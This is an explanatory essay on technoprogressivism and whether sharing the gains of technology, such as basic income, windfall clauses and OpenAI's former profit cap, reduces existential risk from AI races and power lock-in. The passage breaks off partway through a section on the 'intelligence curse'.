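# Technoprogressivism and Existential Safety: Does Sharing the Gains of Technology Make Humanity Safer?

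## What is technoprogressivism, and what does it say about existential risk?

Technoprogressivism is the political view that new technologies free people when democratic governments regulate those technologies and everyone affected gets a fair share of the costs, risks and benefits. It took shape in the early 2000s among left-leaning writers on genetic engineering, life extension and artificial intelligence (AI). Many of its advocates come from transhumanism, the movement to use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing. The technoprogressive domestic programme looks much like European social democracy, with a guaranteed income, public healthcare and strong regulators, plus substantial public funding for ambitious research.

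Technoprogressives regard the world as both too unequal and too dangerous, and they expect democratic control and fair sharing to help humanity survive technologies that could destroy it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Examples include an engineered pandemic that kills everyone and a dictatorship that no later generation could overthrow. Existential safety is both the state of having such risks under control and the work of getting there. Whether sharing the gains of technology adds to existential safety is a separate question from whether sharing is fair. A person could support a basic income because it is fair and still expect it to do nothing about engineered viruses.

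### Carrico's formula

The fullest early definition comes from Dale Carrico, an American critic of technology who developed the idea in essays between 2004 and 2006. In *Technocentrism, Technophilia, and Technophobia* (2005), he argued that technical advance is not true progress unless its costs, risks and benefits are distributed more justly. He also claimed, in a point people quote less often, that democracy, fairness and education are not enough unless scientific progress supplies the means to put them into practice. He contrasted this view with bioconservatism, whose followers distrust technologies that alter human beings, and with the market enthusiasm of people who want innovation left alone.

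The formula fits extinction slightly awkwardly, because the harm would fall on everyone equally. The unfairness is that a developer who risks everyone's survival keeps most of the gains, while the rest of humanity bears the same risk for little or no reward. Sharing the gains evenly would make this fairer, but it would reduce the risk of extinction only if it also changed how developers, governments or citizens behave.

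Carrico thought it would change behaviour, and he proposed three campaigns. The first was for a basic income guarantee, partly so that workers could refuse bad terms and resist technological changes that suited only elites. The second was for universal healthcare, with a grant for people who chose to modify their bodies. The third was for democratic world federalism, an elected layer of government above the nation state, because he saw climate change and weapons proliferation as planetary problems.

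Carrico himself used the term "Existential Risk" in making his case for world government, and he applied it to the system of global trade that he called corporate-militarism. He argued, roughly, that institutions chasing short-term profit respond badly to information that is not immediately profitable, so they underestimate wider dangers. They also neglect people who live far away, which breeds anger, and weapons have become so destructive that angry people can do more damage than ever. He thought all this made environmental collapse, mass killing and the use of weapons of mass destruction more likely. His remedy was legitimate government combined with a "magnificent bribe" of basic income, healthcare, education and renewable energy, and he wrote that only the success of this work could ensure humanity's survival.

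This is a polemic against the American right of 2005, and Carrico offers no evidence for the individual steps. But the mechanism it describes, grievance combined with cheap and powerful weapons, is specific enough that researchers could in principle check it.

Distribution was only half of Carrico's programme. The computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed that humanity give up certain self-replicating technologies, and technology enthusiasts had answered that nobody could enforce such a ban and that the work would simply move to less scrupulous people. Carrico thought this answer had some force, but he pointed out that nobody wants to repeal the laws against murder just because murders still happen. He objected to a ban because it would give up the technologies' benefits. He preferred regulation guided by what he called a proportionate precautionary principle. The graver the possible harm,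 by the consensus of the relevant science, the more justification is required from anyone who would impose it or decline to prevent it. The assessment had to be open and evidence-based, and it had to include everyone with a stake. On this reading, precaution can require people to build things as well as to refrain, and Carrico gave asteroid defences and pandemic tracking as examples.

### Hughes and the institute

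James Hughes, an American bioethicist, reached a similar position as a transhumanist. In his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*, he argued for "democratic transhumanism", a social-democratic version of the movement. Left-wing transhumanists later dropped that name for the better-sounding "technoprogressive", as Hughes recounts in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (2012). Carrico rejected the transhumanist label and expected the people who shared his hopes to turn out to be ordinary progressive Democrats.

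The movement was small. Hughes surveyed the World Transhumanist Association, which had about 5,000 members, three times between 2003 and 2007 and found that its left wing outnumbered its conservatives and libertarians by two to one. By 2007, 16 percent of respondents called themselves technoprogressive.

Its main organisation is the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank that Hughes founded with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. IEET's *2022 Progress Report 2023 Plans* (2022) gives the founding date as 2004, though Hughes has also given 2005. Bostrom is also a central figure in the study of existential risk. In 2001 he published an early and influential analysis of the ways humanity might end, with scenarios from asteroid impacts to totalitarian mind control. He later directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where he set up a programme on global catastrophic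 risks.

Sharing a founder did not give the two fields a common theory. By Hughes's account, technoprogressives and libertarian transhumanists first quarrelled over whether new technologies needed public research funding and safety rules, and whether fair access to human enhancement required universal healthcare. They later disputed whether public policy could do anything useful about catastrophic risks, including extinction. Hughes believed it could. At the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit, Eliezer Yudkowsky hoped to protect humanity by building a friendly superintelligence first. Hughes called this project a form of magical thinking.

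On its current website, the IEET makes its optimism about technology conditional on technologies being "safe and equitably distributed", and lists reducing catastrophic risks among its aims. It presents safety and equitable distribution as two conditions, without claiming that one produces the other.

### The Technoprogressive Declaration

The *Technoprogressive Declaration*, which dates from 22 November 2014, is the closest thing the movement has to a founding charter. A caucus at the Transvision conference in Paris drafted it. The caucus consisted of members of the French Transhumanist Association (also called Technoprog), Amon Twyman of the Institute for Social Futurism, David Wood of the London Futurists, and Hughes for the IEET. Hughes (2014) published the text and invited others to sign.

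The drafters called for a guaranteed income, healthcare and lifelong access to education for every human being. They wanted far more government research into therapies against ageing, and universal access to the resulting treatments. They argued for economic reform because they expected automation to destroy more jobs than it created while longer lives increased the number of old people. Safety was not one of their reasons for that reform, and they even wanted regulators to approve drugs and medical devices faster.

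Two passages deal with catastrophe. Near the beginning, the drafters warn that technology could worsen both inequality and catastrophic risks in the coming decades, or, "especially if democratized and well ...", could bring longer lives and a more secure civilisation. They present inequality and catastrophic risk as two possible effects of badly governed technology, and do not say that inequality causes catastrophe. They also do not promise that wide distribution will bring security by itself, since their condition includes regulation.

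In the other passage, near the end, the drafters commit to working with movements that try to reduce existential risks, alerting them to threats they do not yet take seriously, and proposing technologies that could help. They add that transnational cooperation can meet the threats, an idea Hughes had already worked into a plan for global regulation in 2007. The passage does not mention sharing.

A talk that Hughes announced eight days later even more clearly puts regulation before distribution. According to its summary, IEET's *What is Technoprogressive Thought?* (2014), technologies empower people when democracies regulate them for safety and efficacy "and then" make them universally and equitably available. The main technoprogressive texts do not claim that equality alone will keep humanity safe.

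### The agenda ten years later

Hughes revised the programme after the American election of November 2024 in an essay called *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*. He asks progressives to return to a militant, redistributive social democracy, to treat emerging technologies as a current political issue instead of a distant hypothetical, and to win back faith in government by building large things. Hughes and Eisikovits (2025) date the essay to 2025 in their notes to *Technoprogressivism*, an episode of the podcast they host together.

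Three of his proposals bear on safety. The first is a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, which would start small and grow as automation spreads. The second is to experiment with public ownership of the most powerful AI models, or with running them as public utilities, like water and electricity companies that must serve everyone on regulated terms. He would do this in addition to European Union-style regulation, which he calls a good start. The third is to create new and stronger transnational institutions, which he argues are necessary because of AI risk, bioweapons and nuclear weapons.

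Public ownership is the most interesting of these because a government that owned the strongest AI system could both distribute its profits and decide when it was safe enough to release. Hughes proposes experiments but does not work out a design. His treatment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, will not reassure readers who think AGI is the main existential risk. Elsewhere in the essay, he lists it with reversing ageing and exploring space among the "moonshot" opportunities that would speed up innovation.

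His more recent statements mention the danger more directly. In *Technoprogressivism as 21st-Century Social Democracy* (2026), an address to a London conference in September 2026, Hughes listed AI existential risks among present threats, alongside the climate crisis, the far right and the widening gap between citizens and oligarchs. He argued that without democratic mobilisation and regulation, innovation "inevitably concentrates power, exacerbates inequality, and risks catastrophic harms". His proposed agenda, as he summarises it in *IEET News* (Hughes, 2026), was to fight "technofascism", make AGI a public utility, introduce a basic income, fund longevity research and secure rights over one's own body. The organisers, London Futurists, asked on the event page for *The Technoprogressive Opportunity* how a technoprogressive coalition could counter worldviews more likely to leave humanity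 "diminished, fragmented, or even extinct".

### What is there to share?

These texts use the word "share" for quite different transactions, and the differences matter a great deal for safety. Benefit sharing, in the broad sense, means any deliberate effort to spread the gains of a technology beyond those who build it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Dennis, Manning and colleagues, distinguishes three ways to share the benefits of AI between countries. Its writers work mostly at the Centre for the Governance of AI and other research institutes, and they do not write as technoprogressives.

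A company or state can share money, such as a portion of profits or tax revenue. It can share access to finished systems through applications, an interface that lets outside software use a model, or open release of the model. It can also share the means to build systems: computing power, data, skilled people, and knowledge of how to train a model. Sharing a powerful system or the means to build one is usually called capability sharing.

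Technoprogressives would add decision-making power, meaning votes, board seats or treaty rights over what developers build and when they release it. Dennis and colleagues do not include this in their options, but they recommend giving poorer countries a voice in AI governance.

Each form of sharing gives recipients different powers. Someone who gets a cheque gains purchasing power but no direct control over the technology. Someone who uses a model through a company's servers can do more, for good or ill, but the company can cut them off. It cannot cut off someone who has downloaded the model. A country that receives chips and training methods may become a developer itself, adding another competitor and another place where an accident could happen. A country with a vote can block sensible safety rules as well as reckless projects.

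Technoprogressives have asked for all four kinds of sharing at one time or another. A basic income would share money, universal access to therapies would share access, and world federalism would spread decision power. A May Day newsletter (IEET, 2026) advertised a talk in which Hughes called for "universal basic compute", an entitlement to computing power, which moves towards sharing the means to build. An argument that works for basic income may fail completely for computing power.

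### The safety argument in premises

The argument that sharing the gains of technology makes humanity safer is scattered across this literature and related work on AI governance. Put in order, it has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Sharing weakens the race. Developers who compete for an enormous prize have a reason to cut safety in order to finish first. If they will share in the prize whoever wins, that reason shrinks.
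2. Sharing prevents the capture of power. When wealth and control over a technology are widely spread, a small group has more trouble using it to seize a position that later people cannot reverse.
3. Sharing strengthens society's ability to respond. People with secure incomes, good healthcare and working public institutions notice dangers sooner, cooperate more readily and recover better.
4. Sharing wins consent to safety rules. Countries, companies and citizens who receive some of the gains have a reason to accept limits on dangerous work, and something to lose if they break them.

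Therefore wide sharing of the gains lowers the risk of extinction or permanent collapse.

Each of the four premises describes a separate way that sharing could make humanity safer, so any one of them would give some reason to share even if the other three were false. But the conclusion could still be false if all four were true, because sharing might also create a new risk of disaster that outweighs these benefits. The obvious example is giving a dangerous capability to many more people.

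The premises also imply sharing different things. Sharing money might ease a race between two companies. It would do much less to prevent capture, since a dictator can pay everyone a basic income and stay in power, so sharing ownership and votes matters more in that case. Carrico's argument about grievance fits best with the premise about society's ability to respond, but he was thinking of people who might turn to violence, and the policy that reaches them could differ from the one that funds a good public health service.

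Technoprogressives mostly claim that distributing the gains of technology makes humanity safer when combined with enforceable regulation. This is different from claiming that distribution alone makes humanity safer. If a country shared its wealth and still suffered a disaster, that would count against the claim about distribution alone, but not against the joint claim if the country had no effective safety rules. The joint claim is interesting only if sharing adds to the protection regulation provides, by making rules easier to pass or harder to evade, or by reducing dangers the rules don't reach. Otherwise, a government could get the same protection by regulating strictly and sharing nothing.

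Few technoprogressive texts argue for all four steps. Carrico argues at length that concentrated power is dangerous and that profit-driven institutions respond badly to risk. His "bribe" is close to the idea of buying consent, but he has no account of developers racing each other. Hughes focuses mostly on capture. The May 2026 talk, for instance, presented redistribution as a way to keep plutocrats from taking over AI tools. David Wood's *Design commitments for trustworthy technoprogressive governance* (2026) covers capture and the health of institutions, but leaves competitive pressure as an open problem.

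AI governance researchers who do not use the label supply the missing steps. Dennis and colleagues list reducing competitive racing as one possible purpose of benefit sharing, and they suggest tying access to the benefits to compliance with safety protocols, so that a country that ignores the protocols loses something it values. They class these motives as geopolitical, separate from helping poor countries grow or letting them control their own technology. This is awkward for technoprogressives, because a programme that a powerful state designs to secure cooperation may look very different from one designed to be fair. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing to coerce weaker ones, and that it could spread dangerous capabilities or intensify the competition it was meant to reduce.

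## Would sharing the winnings make developers race less recklessly?

In theory, sharing the winnings weakens the race because developers gain less by cutting corners if coming second hurts less. Researchers have put this idea into mathematical models. The models can't predict what a real company will do, but researchers can use them to work out how much sharing it would take to change developers' behaviour, and what kind of prize it would work for.

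### How the race model works

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built the model that much of the later work extends. (Bostrom also co-founded the IEET.) They imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is how fast it could finish if it took no precautions. Capability is random, and every value between 0 and some maximum, μ, is equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI, if it wins, will work as intended instead of causing a disaster.

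Precautions slow a team down, so each team's score is its capability minus its safety (c − s), and the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety matters, because the race ends when the winner switches on its AI.

A disaster is worth 0 to everybody, and a successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity and runs from 0 to 1. At zero enmity, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

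Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader would like to be as safe as possible, since it gains nothing from a disaster, but more safety lowers its score and makes it easier to overtake. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by dropping its own safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under s − Δ to the runner-up, because of the added risk of disaster, while staying in second place is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore does better by overtaking whenever s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e. To avoid being overtaken, the leader must keep its safety to at most Δ/e, unless its lead is at least e, in which case it can be completely safe.

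With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, that chance falls to 60 percent, and at an enmity of 0.2 it falls to zero. The danger in this model comes from the runner-up's desperation rather than the leader's carelessness, so making defeat less painful could help.

Armstrong and colleagues also averaged the risk of disaster over all the leads that chance might produce. With two teams, a maximum capability of 1 and full information, the average risk is e − e²/3, or 67 percent when enmity is 1. With five teams in the same conditions, it is 83 percent, because the top two are usually closer in capability. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the risk with two teams is only 50 percent. To reduce enmity, they suggested building trust, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging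 projects and agreeing on common aims, but they did not consider sharing the profits.

### Adding a windfall clause

The best-known proposal for sharing profits comes from *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019). A windfall clause is an AI developer's promise to give away a set share of any extremely large profits, made before anyone has a serious prospect of earning them. *The Windfall Clause* mainly aims to address unemployment, inequality and political instability, and mentions only in passing that spreading the money across borders might calm international competition.

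*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to the race model using two new quantities. The first, τ, is the pledged share of the prize, from 0 to 1. The second, e_wc, is how much a developer dislikes the winner's use of the pledged money, on the same scale as enmity. When e_wc is 0, the developer values the donation as much as keeping the money, and when it is 1, the developer regards the donation as no better than a disaster.

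The winner keeps a fraction 1 − τ of the prize and gives away τ. Counting what it thinks of the donation, a safe victory is worth 1 − τ·e_wc to it. A loser feels the usual enmity towards the part that the winner keeps, but it values the donation exactly as the winner does, since the same causes receive it whoever wins. The gap between winning and losing therefore shrinks from e to (1 − τ)e. Dividing that gap by the value of a safe victory gives the new, effective enmity:

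e′ = e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ·e_wc)

The division matters because a developer tempted to cut corners weighs how much better winning is than losing against how much a disaster would destroy. A clause reduces recklessness if it shrinks the advantage of winning by more than it shrinks the loss from a disaster. The rest of the race model stays the same, so e′ can replace e.

For two firms with a maximum capability of 1, an enmity of 1, full information and a mild dislike of giving the money away (e_wc = 0.2), the risk of disaster is e′ − e′²/3. The 9.8 percent pledge in the table below is what a firm would owe under the original windfall clause if it made $5 trillion a year.

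| Share of the prize pledged | Effective enmity | Risk of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 67% | 0.17 |
| 9.8% | 0.92 | 64% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 45% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.12 | 12% | 0.68 |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0.80 |

Pledging half the prize more than doubles each firm's expected payoff, from about 0.17 to 0.36, so joining is in both firms' interest. Without the pledge, a firm has only a one-in-six chance of winning and avoiding a disaster, and it gets nothing otherwise. The pledge shrinks the prize but makes the firm much more likely to survive to enjoy it.

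Bova and colleagues found that this holds widely. In a milder race, with an enmity of 0.5 and more of the result depending on skill, firms would still pledge the entire prize if their dislike of the donation was at most about 0.4. In the harsher race of the table, the limit is 0.83, so firms will accept a more distasteful donation when the race is more dangerous. Firms may also refuse to pledge part of the prize but agree to pledge all of it. If the firms in the table had a dislike of 0.8 instead of 0.2, they would refuse to pledge half the prize because their expected payoff would fall to 0.14, but they would pledge all of it because that would raise the payoff to 0.20.

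The schedule that O'Keefe and colleagues originally proposed is much gentler than this. It works like income tax brackets, with thresholds set as shares of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A firm owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world product, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent on profits between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that. In their example, a firm that makes $5 trillion in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion, would give away about $488 billion. That is under a tenth of its profits, and in the race model it would lower the risk by only three percentage points. Even a firm whose profits equalled the whole of world product would owe only 47 percent of them.

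The gentle schedule makes the clause cheap to sign. For a firm with a 1 percent chance of such profits, O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the present cost at about $650 million, roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. Pledging 90 percent of the same profits would cost about $6 billion on the same assumptions. A board could probably defend the smaller sum to shareholders as ordinary philanthropy, but the larger one would need a different justification, such as the effect on rivals' behaviour.

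### When the prize is power

The result depends heavily on how much developers value the shared use of the winnings. Suppose that they regard it as no better than a disaster, so that e_wc is 1. The factor (1 − τ)/(1 − τ·e_wc) then equals 1 for any pledge short of the whole prize, so neither enmity nor risk falls. The pledge makes winning less attractive, but it also reduces what a developer would lose in a disaster by the same proportion. A firm in the worked example that pledged half the prize on these terms would only halve its payoff, from 0.17 to 0.08, so it would refuse to sign.

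An e_wc of 1 is hard to believe for a company chasing profits, because few executives think that paying for hospitals is as bad as human extinction. It is much more plausible for a government, which often fears that losing would leave it subordinate to the winner. Such a government might gladly take a share of its rival's AI revenue and still find that rival's dominance intolerable.

Bova and colleagues assume that the prize is divisible, and say it could equally be market share or economic power. Market share can be split, but a decisive military advantage would stop being decisive if it were shared. If power makes up nine tenths of the prize and money one tenth, then giving away all the money amounts to a pledge of about 10 percent, and the risk in the worked example falls only from 67 to 64 percent. Something similar may be true inside companies, where a founder who wants to be the first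 to build superintelligence, or to decide what it does, can share the profits without giving up either goal.

Some governments might also hate losing more than the race model allows. Armstrong and colleagues capped enmity at 1, which excludes teams that would rather have a disaster than see a rival win. More realistically, officials may take large gambles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that they could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

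Models of races between states support the idea that making defeat less painful reduces the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that must each decide whether to deploy a risky technology at once or wait until they understand it better. When the states are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind waits, and uses the technology only if it catches up. When they are very hostile and the state that is behind is fairly capable, it gambles on deploying early. The danger then falls if that state catches up, because it no longer needs to gamble. Reducing hostility therefore makes the race safer in this model too, but profit-sharing would reduce hostility only if money were a large part of what the states were fighting over.

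In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give two states a simpler choice. Each can either pause work on superintelligence or race and accept a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they allow catastrophe to be much worse than losing the race. They also include the winner's advantage, W, which ranges from 0, where the loser of a safe race does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.

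Their formulas show how much reducing the winner's advantage, W, makes a pause easier to sustain. Take two evenly matched states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible. If the winner takes everything, a mutual pause holds only when each state thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If W falls to 0.7, the figure drops to 0.8. But these thresholds apply only when each state trusts the other to pause. A state that expects its rival to keep racing will pause alone only if a catastrophe is 8.9 times as bad as victory is good, or 5.9 times with the smaller advantage. So even when the winner's advantage is smaller, each state still needs a way to know that the other has stopped.

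The winner's advantage in this model depends on hostility, the benefits that spill over to the loser, and how quickly AI turns into military superiority. A government can share the benefits by treaty, but this does little about how quickly a lead in AI becomes a military one. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing access to AI systems, or the resources to build them, could even intensify the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes that states trade knowledge for restraint instead, although that bargain concerns following rules rather than sharing the winnings.

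### Newer models of company races

Profit-sharing has a better chance of working between companies, and a recent model suggests that it could help a great deal. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modelled three AI companies that each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Going faster leaves less time to learn how to make the systems safe, and a catastrophe caused by any one company ruins all three. If they survive, each company keeps a business worth something, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. A company that arrives earlier has better odds of winning that prize.

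Gan starts from a scenario in which the prize makes up half of the industry's total value and racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Halving the prize's share of the total cuts the share of computing power that companies devote to research from 50 percent to about 8 percent, and the chance of catastrophe to 49 percent. The three companies could do this by agreeing to divide half of the prize equally, whoever won. If they divided all of it, arriving first would earn nothing extra, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 12 percent.

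A binding rule that set one research speed for everybody would lower the risk further, to 6 percent. Sharing the prize does less because a company with no prize to win still counts only its own losses from a catastrophe and ignores what its rivals would lose. Even so, sharing the whole prize would close 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common speed limit in this scenario. The scenario assumes that racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which is at the high end of the range that Gan considers. If the chance is 25 percent, sharing the whole prize closes 69 percent of the gap.

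Gan did not model a windfall clause as such, but where the money goes matters here too. If each company gave away the same fraction of everything it earned, to causes it cared nothing about, the payoffs would shrink in proportion and the companies would race exactly as before, as in the windfall model when e_wc is 1. To slow the race, the agreement has to reduce the extra reward for being first, either by taxing that reward alone or by passing some of it to the losing companies. Paying the losers would probably do the most for safety, but it's a strange form of fairness because the money would go to other AI companies.

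Voluntary safety pledges don't change that reward. In September 2026, six large AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but includes no penalties or limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race in the model, because each company would still gain as much from speeding up.

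Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, question whether companies need to share anything before they will slow down. In their model, two firms can change speed at any moment and see each other do so. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the firms are in danger only when the more capable firm gets ahead of it. If the danger is high enough, they restrain themselves without outside help, because each firm would lose its future profits in a disaster and can see that the other is holding back. When the danger is moderate, they might race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. When the danger is low, they race, and under some further conditions they never stop.

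So a shared fear of disaster can partly restrain developers, as technoprogressives want shared wealth to do. Sharing the prize would probably help most when companies think the danger is too small to justify slowing down, or when they cannot see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a time. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that information about rivals makes races more dangerous. In their model each team makes a single choice, so learning that a rival is close only gives it a reason to cut corners. When firms can respond to each other over months or years, seeing a rival hold back gives them a reason to do the same.

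Some evidence from real people supports the emphasis on the losing team. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simplified race chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and that they also responded to their opponent's earlier actions. Their attitudes to risk alone did not explain their behaviour. The race model predicts this pattern, although people playing a short game have much less at stake than a company or a state.

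### Who has to join, and what safety costs

Bova and colleagues get round the problem of holdouts by requiring a winner to pay only if all its competitors signed the clause too, so no firm risks giving up its winnings while others keep theirs. But a single holdout, such as a company that dislikes the idea or a state laboratory that no contract can bind, would cancel the whole arrangement.

Suppose only one of the two firms in the worked example promises half the prize, whether or not the other does the same. Its rival becomes less desperate, because it would gain something if the pledger won. The pledger would still get nothing if its rival won, so it races as hard as before when it is behind. The average risk of disaster falls from 67 to 57 percent, slightly less than half the reduction that two pledges would bring. Both firms are better off than with no pledge, but the one that promised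 nothing gains more.

Pledges reduce the risk less when more firms are racing. If five firms all pledge half the prize, the risk falls from 83 to about 70 percent. With two firms, it starts lower and falls further. Bova and colleagues stress that firms have more reason to sign in a crowded race. But five firms would have to pledge more to be as safe as two.

The race model also assumes that a team can reduce the risk to zero by going slowly enough, and that precautions don't affect what its product is worth. In practice, customers may pay for reliability, in which case competition would already reward some safety and there would be less for a windfall clause to fix. It is also possible that nobody knows how to make a very capable system safe at any speed. Sharing the winnings could then make every company willing to be careful, but they still wouldn't know how, and the main benefit would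 be time for research.

Progress in safety can lead developers to take more risks. In the model of Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, states that were avoiding the riskiest technology may deploy it once it becomes somewhat safer, which can cancel the improvement or even reverse it. Gan finds a milder effect among companies, which race faster when safety research becomes more productive and so lose between 26 and 34 percent of the benefit. Sharing the prize would complement safety research because it reduces the temptation to use each safety gain to go faster.

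### Would the winner keep its promise?

A company that had just built the most powerful technology in history might not feel bound by a contract it signed years earlier. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about contractual loopholes, clever accounting and deliberate evasion. They think careful drafting and monitoring could address some of these problems, but the clause alone probably could not stop a firm from openly breaching it. Bova and colleagues add that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it.

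They reply that firms have a lot to gain from staying in. They compare an early clause, which firms sign before anyone knows who is ahead, with a late one, which they sign once everybody's capabilities are public. Learning the truth usually makes the leader want to stay in, which matters because an early promise would be worth little if the leader then wanted to leave. Without a clause, a leader with a narrow lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1 has only a 20 percent chance of winning and avoiding a disaster. If it dislikes donating at 0.2, its best option is a clause that takes 83 percent of the prize from whoever wins, which is just enough to make the race completely safe. This raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.20 to 0.83. The leader might try to negotiate an early clause down to that level, but it would rather keep the early clause than have none.

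One exception is a leader so far ahead that it can already be completely safe without losing its lead. Such a developer gains nothing from the clause and would prefer not to have it. This is less worrying because the developer is no longer under pressure to cut corners.

The more serious gap is that the argument covers only the period before the race ends. Once a firm has won safely, the clause can no longer reduce the risk, and the firm can only lose by paying. In the last example, the winner ends up with 0.83 if it keeps the promise and 1 if it breaks it. Rivals can foresee this, and a promise they don't expect the winner to keep won't make them less desperate. If everyone in the worked example thinks there is a one-half chance that the winner will pay, a pledge of half the prize has the same effect as a pledge of a quarter, and the risk of disaster is 58 percent instead of 45.

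Bova and colleagues recognise that the winner might renege, and they argue that the large gains from a credible clause give firms a powerful incentive to find ways of binding themselves. That seems right, but the incentive doesn't ensure that a way exists, and there may be none if the technology makes its owner stronger than the courts.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI once made a promise of this general kind. In 2019, when it was a nonprofit setting up a for-profit arm, it capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive up to a hundred times what they had put in, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. Somebody who invested $1 billion on those terms could take out $100 billion before the sharing began. But in the extreme case that matters for the race, where one company captures a large part of the world economy, most of the money would have gone to the nonprofit.

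The company gave up the cap in a restructuring completed on 28 October 2025. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose written into its legal form, and Microsoft received a 27 percent stake (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and initially held a 26 percent stake. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, valued the foundation's shares at about $130 billion and said it would receive more if the company reached a certain valuation.

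The Foundation probably does better under the new arrangement if OpenAI is merely very successful, because its ownership stake gives it a share from the first dollar, but it does worse if OpenAI succeeds so greatly that investors' returns would have gone far above the cap. In the race model's terms, the pledged share in the most extreme outcomes has dropped from nearly all of the excess to about a quarter. If both firms in the worked example shared 26 percent of the prize, the risk of disaster would be 58 percent.

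The need for money seems to have been a large part of why OpenAI dropped the cap. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*, SoftBank could have cut its investment from $30 billion to $20 billion if the conversion had not gone ahead. Investors whose money OpenAI needed to keep up in the race were thus putting pressure on its promise to share the winnings years before anyone had won anything. Two state attorneys general negotiated over the restructuring for many months, then let it go ahead without the cap.

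This doesn't refute Bova and colleagues, whose argument for staying in an agreement assumes that all the competitors have signed it. OpenAI's main rivals had no equivalent cap, so it had to compete for capital with companies that could offer unlimited returns. The episode does suggest that a developer acting alone will struggle to keep such a promise while the race is still on, and that future proposals should specify who could veto a change.

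A developer may find it harder to take back shares that others already own than to break a promise to donate later, and some proposals for public wealth funds, which would hold company shares for citizens, rely on this. Shareholders still depend on directors who will stand up to management. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, a critical account, argues that four of the company's eight directors plausibly fail to qualify as independent, although the company has classed them as independent. Shareholders also depend on courts to enforce their rights, and a winner strong enough to ignore its promises to donate could ignore its shareholders too.

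## Does sharing wealth stop a few people or machines from taking permanent control?

A company that won the race to build powerful AI might become strong enough to ignore its promises, its shareholders and the courts. If that company, or a government that controlled it, then kept power indefinitely, the result would be lock-in, a situation that later generations could not reverse. Lock-in can be an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies, because humanity would permanently lose the ability to choose its future. It could also end in extinction if those in power had no reason to keep everybody else alive.

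People have escaped dictatorships in the past partly because dictators need a lot of help. They need people to grow food, pay taxes, run ministries and serve in the army, and those people can strike, work slowly or refuse to shoot. If AI systems and robots did all this work, a ruler would lose much less by mistreating the population.

Past changes in technology have altered how many people rulers need. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite of charioteers dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, so mass infantry replaced the charioteers. Power spread more widely and economic inequality fell. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, take this example from MacInnes and colleagues and fear that AI could favour a small elite again.

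### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue that states, corporations and other large organisations look after ordinary people partly because people bring in money, as taxes or profits. They also do so because people can keep the powerful in place or remove them, by voting or by threatening revolt. A state that taxes its citizens' work gets richer when they do, so it has selfish reasons to build schools, run honest courts and provide a safety net for people who take risks.

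Governments would lose their financial reason to invest in their citizens if AI did nearly all paid work better, faster or more cheaply than people. Drago and Laine expect companies to hire fewer junior staff, then replace employees layer by layer up to the managers. Government revenue would come from AI companies and the firms that use AI, so states would gain little from funding schools, even if parents still wanted human teachers. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the tendency of countries with a lot of oil or minerals to neglect their citizens.

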